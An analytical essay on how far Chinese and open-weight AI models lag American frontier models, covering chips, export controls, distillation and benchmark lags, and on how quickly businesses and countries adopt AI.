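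Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that advanced weapons have become much harder to imitate. Germany could match HMS *Dreadnought* within a few years because its civilian industry already had most of the skills needed. A modern fighter has so many parts working together near their physical limits that stolen blueprints are not enough to copy it. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in organisations that built earlier aircraft. Gilli and Gilli cite China's long struggle to make engines for its stealth fighters as an example.

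Advanced AI chips are much like those engines. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest circuits, and China has spent years trying to build its own. A trained model is a file of numbers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes that file, so anyone can download a perfect copy. Outsiders can learn a good deal about even a secret model from its answers. Gerschenkron's argument therefore fits AI software better, while Gilli and Gilli's fits the hardware. Abramovitz's argument helps explain why most countries have built nothing near the frontier, although their researchers can read the same papers as everyone else.

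### What a developer needs

To train a frontier model, a developer runs calculations on many thousands of chips for weeks or months, usually after many smaller experiments. The developer needs five main inputs, and different institutions control each one.

| Input | Main suppliers | Who can withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Designers such as Nvidia, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC | Governments that license exports, above all the United States |
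| Electricity | Utilities and private power plants | Grid operators and planning authorities |
| Capital | Technology companies, investors and some states | Investors who doubt the returns |
| Researchers | Universities and rival developers | Immigration authorities, and employers who pay more |
| Unpublished know-how | People who have trained earlier models | Developers that keep their methods secret |

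American companies have far more money to spend than Chinese ones. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five American companies will spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, against about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, a ratio of about 7.5 to 1. The American lead in AI computing power is larger, roughly 16 to 1 according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, probably in part because Chinese companies can't freely buy the best chips. The gap between individual developers can be even wider. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined.

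Much of this money goes into single sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (September 2026) ranks xAI's Colossus 2 first, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Few countries have anything comparable. The United States and China together hold more than 80 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, according to Nagar and Eaves's *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (2026).

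Heffernan thinks China is catching up quickly in supplying electricity to data centres, but much more slowly in making advanced chips. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing number stay to work there. But American companies can outbid Chinese ones for staff. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

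According to Heffernan's figures, private investors put about 23 times as much into AI in the United States as in China in 2025, though Chinese state funds make the comparison uncertain. DeepSeek got its money from the hedge fund that founded it, a substitute of the kind Gerschenkron described. China's six leading AI companies also have little revenue, together about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic bring in, partly because they give away many of their best models.

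### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China since October 2022, and has revised the rules several times. In January 2026 it began to allow case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the best. The new policy had apparently made little difference by August, when Nvidia forecast its revenue assuming no data-centre sales in China, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates* (2026).

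Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is accused of training partly on restricted chips in countries such as Thailand. China's embassy has called the accusations entirely unfounded. Ahmed (2026) wrote in November, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that export controls, China's still-maturing chips and a crackdown on copying could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

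Export controls on chips may have encouraged some of the efficiency that made DeepSeek famous. Epoch AI points out that a developer short of chips has more reason to try risky methods that could save computing power, while a failure in a very large training run wastes much more. But the shortage also makes new methods harder to test. Even MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power on experiments than on the final training of the models they release.

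### From GPT-3 to DeepSeek

OpenAI published a detailed paper on its language model GPT-3 in May 2020 but did not release the model's parameters. In *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022), Ben Cottier traced nine similar models. Huawei and the South Korean company Naver announced models of comparable size within about a year, and in May 2022 Meta gave approved researchers the parameters of its own replica. Cottier concluded that limited access to computing power had slowed others the most. Few could afford to replicate the model, even with its methods published.

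OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4 in 2023 than it had about its earlier models. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that more than a year passed before an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, matched GPT-4 on a test of unusual machine-learning problems. Others copied the next important step much faster. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, and four months later DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model.

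OpenAI had not published its method for o1 either, so secrecy alone can't explain the difference. At the time, adding reasoning to an existing model was much cheaper than training a model the size of GPT-4 from scratch. OpenAI had also shown that the idea worked. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners attempted seriously once someone had done it. In biology, a small academic team working from limited public information came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release.

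DeepSeek's reported training cost of about $6 million covered only the final training of the model on which R1 was built, not earlier research and experiments. The figure briefly made it seem that almost anyone could follow. Epoch AI guesses that R1 used about a tenth of the computing power of o1, but calls the o1 figure speculative.

Since then, the group of followers has grown, mostly in China. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, notes that the most discussed open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, whereas a year or so earlier they almost always came from Meta. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of capable Chinese developers against three American leaders. This makes China less dependent on any one company, though dozens of developers must share a limited supply of chips.

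Europe's best-known developer, Mistral AI in France, has had more trouble keeping up. Its Mixtral 8x22B, released in April 2024, scored 121 on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests, slightly below the 126 of the GPT-4 version released 13 months earlier. Mistral's smaller budget is a more likely reason for the lag than American export controls or a shortage of talent, because French companies can buy Nvidia's chips and Europe has plenty of trained researchers. This suggests that lifting the controls would not be enough by itself to bring China to the frontier.

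### Whether copying favours followers

A technique that helps every developer equally doesn't help a follower catch up. If the leader has ten times a follower's computing power and both learn to use theirs twice as well, the tenfold gap remains. Epoch AI therefore judges each way of copying by how much more it helps the follower than the leader.

Publication and staff movement seem to help leaders as well as followers. Leaders read the papers and inspect the open-weight models that followers release. Researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral, but others leave universities and small developers for the companies with the most computing power. California, where several leading developers are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Researchers who change employers can spread know-how that nobody has written down, though the companies that pay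 the most probably gain the most.

A follower that knew the leader's methods perfectly would still need time to catch up, because it may need a new training run of perhaps three months, and the leader keeps working during that time.

Followers probably gain most from training on the leader's outputs, which people in the industry loosely call distillation. A developer sends a stronger model many prompts, records its answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The follower pays for the answers but not for the research behind them. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models, and MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) this way. Google has complained that someone sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts for the same purpose, Fast Company Middle East reports.

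DeepSeek's own experiments give some idea of what distillation can transfer. It trained smaller models, which Alibaba had released, on R1's answers.

| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
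| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model distilled from R1 kept most of R1's skill at mathematics but less than half of its science score, so the reductions in computing power look very large when only a narrow skill is considered. Epoch AI thinks distillation might reduce the computing power needed for a broad range of tasks several times over, though the evidence is patchy. That would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it. A follower must also do its own training by trial and error to match the leader's reasoning across many kinds of task, and the leader can withhold its best models from the public.

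### How quickly computing needs fall

Followers also benefit because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months (plausible range: five to 14 months). Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI had earlier found that it halved every 16 months for image recognition between 2012 and 2019. These central estimates imply that the computing power needed fell by a factor of 2.8 per year for language models and 1.7 per year for image recognition.

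How long a follower takes to catch up depends heavily on how quickly better methods reduce the computing power a model requires. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the computing power the leader used for its current model and never gets more. With better methods alone, it could match that model after about 27 months if the requirement halves every eight months, 17 months if it halves every five, and 47 months if it halves every 14. Measured lags are usually much shorter, so followers must be adding chips, copying, or improving their own methods faster than these estimates suggest.

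Some improvements, including the transformer according to Epoch AI, work better at large scale, so an average rate of improvement may overstate what a small developer can achieve. Individual models still show how far computing needs have fallen. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, used a fifth of the original GPT-4's training computation, yet it scored 20 points higher on Epoch AI's index. xAI's Grok 4 scored only about one point higher than DeepSeek-V3.2, despite using perhaps 120 times as much computation. The computation figure for Grok 4 is speculative, but such a large difference makes it unlikely that computing power alone determines a model's quality.

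Heffernan reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that a sixteenfold American advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead roughly in half. This matches the observed lag of about six and a half months. But it leaves little of the difference to be explained by publication, staff movement or China's own inventions, which probably also shortened the lag.

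### Measured lags

Researchers usually measure a lag by taking a follower's best model and finding when the leader first had one as good. Epoch AI did this for open-weight models for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using the same index. It counted an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model was significantly better at the 5 per cent level, which gave an average lag of four months. The average rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher.

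The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body known as CAISI, uses a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability *θ* for each model *i* and a difficulty *δ* for each task *j*. The probability that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

CAISI (2026) applied this method to DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring. DeepSeek's model scored 800 on a rescaled version of *θ*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A gap that size means GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

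In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight and closed models only on hacking skills, using 70 short tasks and simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier on the short tasks and one released almost seven months earlier on the simulated attacks. The institute regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

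*How far behind are open models* measures, on each of 17 tests, the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing so. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer result, from October 2026, for GLM-5.3.

| Source | Follower and leader | Kind of test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models | Broad index | 4, or 6 by a stricter rule |
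| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models | Broad index | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | Five fields, some tests private | About 8 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open and closed models | Public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open and closed models | Private tests | 8–10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models | Hacking | 4–7 |
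| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Hacking | 6–7 |

AISI had found a lag of six to ten months on hacking through most of 2025, so its series shows the gap narrowing. Epoch AI's October figure comes from different tests, so it is not evidence that the gap then widened. *How far behind are open models* finds that the general gap was smallest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

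### Why a test score can mislead

The tests DeepSeek chose put V4 Pro about two months behind the best American models, while CAISI's put it about eight months behind. V4 Pro did almost as well as GPT-5.5 on three mathematics contests, where both scored 96 per cent or more. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44 per cent against GPT-5.5's 78. CAISI is part of the American government, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results, which makes its comparison more convincing than DeepSeek's.

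Developers may train on questions that resemble those in public tests, or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. This would explain why open models look closer to closed models on public tests than on private tests. The gap in ordinary work could be wider still, since large closed developers have more customers and get more feedback from them. Leading developers also keep some of their best models private, so those models don't appear in the comparisons.

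Other errors can make Chinese and open models look further behind than they are. Researchers who want to keep their test questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from open models. Developers of closed models may have had some access to questions from supposedly private tests, which would inflate their models' scores.

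A lag in months also doesn't show how much better the leader is. yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that in June GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older on another index, but it scored 51 when the best closed model scored 60. All these measurements show the age of the closed model that today's best open model can match, not how long followers will need to match today's best closed model. If a leader has just made an unusually large advance, nobody can measure how long it takes to copy until someone has copied it.

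Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how much the choice of test matters. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026, ten weeks after Amodei estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). Kimi K3 beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at designing web pages in comparisons by Arena, an AI evaluator. Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

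A week later, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a test using 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code, Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. The tests were few, but both showed a clear gap.

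The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference, which is plausible but unproven. American developers block many hacking requests in their public models, so a rival that copied those models' answers would get few examples of advanced attacks but plenty of web pages.

A follower can become useful to customers while it is still well behind on the hardest problems, because the gap hardly matters for some work. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports a test by Bloomberg Businessweek in which seven models built a website for an imaginary coffee shop. Most of the sites worked fully. Kimi K3 did the job for $11.91 and Anthropic's Fable 5 for $48.99. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi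 K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

### When AI helps to build AI

Leaders may lengthen their lead by using their own models for research. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. A company with more chips can run more copies of its models as researchers, as well as larger experiments, so its lead could grow even if its advantage in computing power stayed the same.

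The developers' own figures suggest rapid change. Anthropic says that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). Humans still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration*, says it has built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. These self-reported measurements of how much work AI does don't show how much sooner the next model will arrive, because the remaining work, such as choosing research questions or waiting for experiments, may limit the speed of development.

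If research does speed up, the effect on followers depends on whether they speed up too. Suppose a follower is six months behind and the leader's progress doubles in speed. After a year, the leader has made two years' worth of progress at the old rate, and a follower still working at that rate is 18 months of work behind. If both double their speed, the follower can cover the original six-month gap in three months. If copying takes six months however fast the leader moves, the follower stays six months behind, but the difference in ability doubles.

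Followers can use released models, including the leader's, to speed up their own research, and can copy the models' answers. A leader could prevent this by keeping its best model for internal use, but would then give up revenue that could have bought more chips. Its choice will probably depend on how much investors will pay for a model that customers can't use, and on whether it thinks its lead is worth more than the sales.

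## Who puts AI to use, and how fast

People in most countries can use a new AI model the day a developer releases it, but they may need much longer to reorganise their work enough to gain a lot from it. American factories bought their first electric motors in the 1880s but didn't get most of the benefit until the 1920s. If AI follows the same course, a country that builds no models has decades to learn to use models built elsewhere well. But if AI agents can do much of the reorganising themselves, starting late could put a country at a far greater disadvantage.

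### Why the spread might take decades

The best-known case for slow spread is Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. In 2025, they wrote in their newsletter of the same name that the effects would be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly".

Their reason is that a laboratory advance goes through several stages before it raises output, each with its own speed. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, list what slows each stage.

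| Stage | Example | What slows it | How to measure progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same popular ideas | Benchmarks |
| Products | An AI code editor | A capable model may still be unreliable | Experiments on how much the product helps |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous | Surveys |
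| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, laws and habits have to change | Economic statistics |

A model that can pass the bar exam may still be unable to do much of a lawyer's daily work, which differs from answering exam questions. Reliability also matters more at work than in a test. If an AI assistant gets 19 out of 20 invoices right, someone still has to check all 20 to find the mistake.

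When a mistake could kill someone, a careful organisation runs a small trial and counts the errors before extending the system. Google began work on self-driving cars in 2009, and its sister company Waymo first opened driverless rides to the general public in 2020, in part of Phoenix. This caution slowed the cars' development as well as their adoption, because they improved by driving on real roads. Narayanan expects the same in other fields because he thinks models have finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing.

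Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI only if someone checks whether it is safe. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program from the medical-records company Epic to warn of sepsis, but it missed two-thirds of cases when University of Michigan researchers tested it in 2021.

Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter separates deployment, which gives people access to a capability, from diffusion, which depends on how much they use it and for what. In surveys by the American Medical Association, most doctors used AI, often to transcribe notes. But the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024.

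Another of their examples partly weakens their argument. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose one on any given day. OpenAI then released GPT-5, which selected reasoning automatically, and use of reasoning rose sharply. Most users had apparently not learned which model to pick, and a single product change removed the need to.

### Whether AI can do the co-invention

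Unlike an electric motor, an AI agent might be able to redesign the workplace around it. It could write the software that connects it to a company's records, test the result and explain the new procedure to the staff. Each better model would then lower the cost of co-invention, the work of adapting an organization to a new technology, and a shortage of engineers would matter less. For many factory owners, that cost had made it sensible to wait before switching to electric motors.

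In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected companies to find early models hard to install. Later agents would be easier to adopt, because a company could give them work as it would a new remote employee. These agents might arrive before anyone had finished installing the early models, so the economic benefits could come in a jump.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* also reports a suggestion that an AI that became extremely good at programming might pick up general skills and advance in other fields without much feedback. If so, new inventions would not depend on each generation of products spreading first.

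Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the main barriers lie outside AI systems, so a better system can't remove them. They point to air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious to everyone. An agent might write modern software for it, but regulators, airlines and controllers would still have to agree to switch. They concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly.

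Slow adoption so far can't settle this dispute, because Aschenbrenner's account also predicts a slow start. *AI is not normal technology* objects that gradual early effects don't show that AI resembles earlier technologies.

If agents can do the co-invention, small firms without engineers should begin to catch up with large ones, and finished output should rise nearly as fast as the tasks that AI speeds up. If the barriers are mostly legal and organisational, better models should do little to narrow the gap between firms or raise finished output.

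If AI companies no longer needed to send people to help their customers, that would also be telling. In 2025 OpenAI's engineers were working with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on recommendations for applying pesticide. Detroit Edison's free installation of factory motors served the same purpose.

### What the business surveys count

Between 17 and 20 per cent of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The figure comes from a representative survey that the bureau runs every two weeks. According to a Federal Reserve note (2026), before November 2025 the bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services". It now asks whether the business used AI in "any of its business functions". A bakery that used a chatbot only to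 write job adverts could correctly have answered no to the old question and would answer yes to the new one.

Under the old question, about 9 per cent of firms used AI in June 2025. Much of the apparent doubling over the next half year probably came from the new wording, so the two series are not directly comparable.

Adoption did grow within each series, but less dramatically. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) calculates that adoption under the old question rose 68 per cent in the year to September 2025, or about four percentage points from a low base. According to a government working paper reported by TechInformed, adoption under the new question rose from about 18 per cent around the end of 2025 to just over 21 per cent in the second quarter of 2026.

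The share of firms using AI rose three percentage points in half a year, faster than electric motors' share of factory power, which rose about two points a year between 1899 and 1909. But a firm counts as using AI if one person uses it for one task, while the electricity figure measures how much of the work motors did. On this evidence, AI is reaching firms faster than electricity did, but nobody knows whether it is changing them faster.

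Businesses have become better at predicting their use of AI. In 2023 they expected the share using it to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 per cent. At the end of 2025 just over 20 per cent expected to be using AI within six months, very close to the share that did. In the months to May 2026, 20 to 23 per cent expected to use it within six months, so they were not planning a large increase.

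Firm size greatly affects these counts because most businesses are tiny. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that 18 per cent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that these firms employed 32 per cent of workers. In a separate survey of individuals, which Allen also cites, about 41 per cent used generative AI for work.

If these surveys covered the same people, at least 9% of workers would be using AI at firms that said they did not use it, even if everyone at the other firms used it. The surveys don't match that closely, but some employees are clearly using chatbots that their employers have not adopted or don't know about.

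### Agents and profits

Large companies are well ahead of smaller ones in using AI agents. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report a survey that McKinsey ran in May and June. They define agents as systems built on general AI models that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by themselves. Among respondents from organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40 per cent said their organisation was scaling agents, meaning it had gone beyond experiments and pilots in at least one function. That share was up from 27 per cent a year earlier, while at smaller organisations it stayed at 22 per cent.

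One would expect the opposite if agents were already doing the co-invention for firms that lack engineers. A single year may be too short to judge, and small firms may be waiting for software suppliers to build agents into products they already use.

McKinsey's 1,719 respondents again came disproportionately from large companies. More than a third of those counted by company size worked for organisations above the $1 billion line, so the results are a poor guide to small businesses.

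Only 37 per cent of respondents said AI had added anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, about the same as a year earlier. Yet 80 per cent said it had made them personally more productive. About a fifth said the cost of running AI had limited their use of it.

The flat profit figure is weaker evidence of failure than it looks. If all insurers cut costs with AI and competition forces them to lower prices, customers gain but profits may not change. People are also poor judges of their own productivity. The question covers only whether AI contributed anything at all, so a company whose gain grew tenfold would give the same answer in both years.

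Another survey answer supports the view that organisations will put AI to use faster. Almost a third of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy some piece of software because it could build it with coding agents. Fitting software to one company's needs is a common kind of co-invention, and agents seem to have made it cheaper in these cases.

### More code, slightly more software

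Programming offers the best measurements of how faster tasks translate into finished products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

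The figures below show the estimated effect of using all three generations of AI coding tools. The first, autocomplete, suggests code as the developer types. Agents came next, and they write and edit code while the developer works alongside them. The newest agents work alone on a task until they finish it.

| Stage of the work | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | About 150% |
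| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to human bottlenecks. A developer can produce far more code with AI, but people still have to review it, decide what to include and prepare a release. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. A value well below 1 means that each is of little use without the other.

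A simplified version of their model shows how severe this is. Let *X* be the amount of code, *H* the human effort that turns it into a product, and *Y* the output. With equal weights on the two inputs and an elasticity of 0.25,

$$Y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3}+\tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If *X*, *H* and *Y* all start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent. Unlimited code raises it by only 26 per cent, because human effort has not changed. To raise output further, a firm needs more reviewers or AI that can review the code.

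The newer agents have so far eased this bottleneck only slightly. Autocomplete alone raised commits by 36 per cent and releases by 10 per cent. With all the tools, the increase in releases was three times as large, but the increase in commits was five times as large, so a smaller share of the extra work reached users.

Even a finished program may not find users. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps on four marketplaces, including those of Apple and Google. The number of new apps has risen since the middle of 2025, sharply in Apple's store and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, but the data can't show which.

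The study leaves out the software that companies write for their own use. Many of McKinsey's respondents said they were now building such software instead of buying it, so some of the missing output may be inside firms. The developers also chose when to adopt a tool, and people often try a new tool when they are about to get busy. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by running the same comparison on coding tools that don't use AI.

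### Why consumers are ahead

OpenAI reported 400 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2025, 800 million that October and more than 900 million in February 2026. A weekly user is anyone who opens ChatGPT at least once in a week, so someone who asks one question about a recipe counts the same as someone who uses it for 40 hours of work.

Kapoor and Narayanan argued that ChatGPT's rapid early growth was misleading. It reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it had apparently only doubled that number, which suggested that everyone curious about it had already tried it. Later growth shows that the slowdown was temporary. Their argument that two months is too short for anyone to reorganise their work is stronger.

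Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that 73 per cent of messages from consumer accounts in June 2025 were unrelated to work, up from 53 per cent a year earlier.

A person planning a holiday with a chatbot needs almost no co-invention. The basic service is free, nobody else has to change their habits, and the user can usually notice a bad suggestion. An insurer that uses the same model to settle claims may gain more in the end, but it must first connect the model to customer records, decide who checks its decisions and retrain staff. It must also answer to a regulator when a decision is wrong.

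Use at work can also be widespread but limited to a small share of hours. Narayanan cites an estimate that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI but that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. If it saves a quarter of the time in those hours, labour productivity rises by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent. The estimate dates from when most people used chatbots rather than agents, so the present figure may be higher.

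Some of the time AI saves doesn't add to anyone's output. If lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to write more arguments, each client gets more for the money, but the court still decides one case.

AI as Normal Technology has a good explanation for why AI seems to be spreading faster than it is. People who wanted the internet in the 1990s had to wait until they could afford a computer, and by then many had learned to use it at work or at a friend's house. New AI capabilities reach everybody at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them, even if they usually decide not to.

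### Comparing countries

The countries that build the most advanced models don't lead in the share of people using AI. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimates that 64 per cent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used a generative AI product in the second half of 2025, the highest share of any country. Singapore followed with 61 per cent. The United States was 24th with 28 per cent, and China was at about 16 per cent, close to the world average. The leaders are small, rich and highly connected, so they are easier to cover than a country with large rural areas.

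Microsoft estimates AI use from anonymous data on the use of its own products, adjusted for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. This method probably works badly for China, where most people use Chinese apps on their phones. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body that surveys internet users, counted 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, about 43 per cent of the population. Either this figure or Microsoft's estimate for China must be badly wrong, or the two measure very different things. In either case, China's place in Microsoft's ranking is not reliable.

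In 2025, 20 per cent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The share ranged from 42 per cent in Denmark to 5 per cent in Romania. The EU average is similar to the American one, but the Census Bureau also counts firms with fewer than ten employees, which use AI less. Among firms with at least ten employees, American firms are probably ahead.

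None of these sources shows how intensively people use AI or what they gain from it. This is a serious gap because, over the past two centuries, differences in how much countries used a technology came to matter more than differences in when they first got it.

### Ding on China and the United States

Ding thinks China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning it is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. He told The Wire China that Chinese leaders had drawn the wrong lesson from past industrial revolutions. They concentrate on becoming a centre of innovation, and have met their research spending targets more reliably than their education targets.

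He sorted the indicators in global science and technology indexes into measures of innovation and measures of diffusion. China ranked in or near the world's top ten on the innovation measures, such as the reputation of its three best universities, but its average rank on the diffusion measures, such as links between universities and industry, was in the 40s. China was also far behind the United States in using computers, industrial software and cloud computing (renting computing power over the internet), all of which help businesses use AI.

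Kapoor and Narayanan cite similar gaps and regard them as the real source of the American advantage. Ding says one reason for them is that firms in richer countries have more money to spend on software. A large market with common standards and strong competition also helps.

His measure of AI skills is less convincing. He counts universities with at least one researcher who has published at an established AI conference, and finds 159 in the United States and 29 in China. He intends this low bar to show how widely a country can train ordinary engineers. But his own example of the kind of person China needs is Yuan Wenkai, who runs an automated warehouse for a logistics company and graduated from an ordinary vocational school in Guangdong. The count would probably leave out Yuan's school.

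Ding accepts that some technologies spread very quickly in China. The state can pay for high-speed railways whether or not they make a profit, and a huge population took up mobile payments partly because few people had credit cards. He argues that general-purpose technologies are different because businesses have to find them worth buying.

Industrial robots don't fit that distinction neatly, since businesses buy them to change how they produce things. According to the International Federation of Robotics, Chinese factories installed 295,000 in 2024, more than half of the world total, while American factories installed about 34,000. China has perhaps eight or nine times as many factory workers, so the rate per worker was about the same. But China's income per person is only about a sixth of America's, and on Ding's reasoning its firms should have installed far fewer robots per worker. Subsidies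 partly explain why they matched the American rate.

Chinese businesses may also be able to adopt AI without some of the resources they lack. In early 2025 Chinese manufacturers began selling servers with DeepSeek's models preinstalled, which suited customers who did not want to use the public cloud. By March at least 300 Chinese hospitals had started using the models. Chinese medical researchers warned in the journal *JAMA* that this was too fast to be safe. Nobody has shown that patients or hospitals gained much from this rapid deployment.

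### China's "AI Plus" policy

The Chinese government now has a policy aimed at diffusion. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It calls for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70 per cent "penetration" by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The plan fits poorly with Ding's description of a leadership preoccupied with innovation.

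The plan doesn't define penetration. If officials count phones with a built-in assistant, they could meet the target without anyone working differently. Early counts of factory motors were misleading for the same reason.

The early results don't show that the plan sped up adoption. According to the state survey, China gained 266 million users of generative AI in the first half of 2025, before the plan appeared, and 87 million in the second half. DeepSeek's sudden popularity in January 2025 better explains the surge. No one outside the government seems to have collected comparable figures on how businesses use AI.

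Ding warned in the same interview that a central government can slow adoption by picking particular technologies, because the best uses of a general-purpose technology keep changing. A plan written around image recognition would have looked outdated within three years. AI Plus leaves much of the detail to ministries and provinces, which he would count in its favour.

His judgement that the United States is better placed still seems reasonable for business software, where China is far behind in income, cloud computing and industrial software. It is much less certain for factories and consumers. If diffusion matters as much as he thinks, we would learn more from a survey of Chinese firms, which China lacks, than from the next comparison of models.

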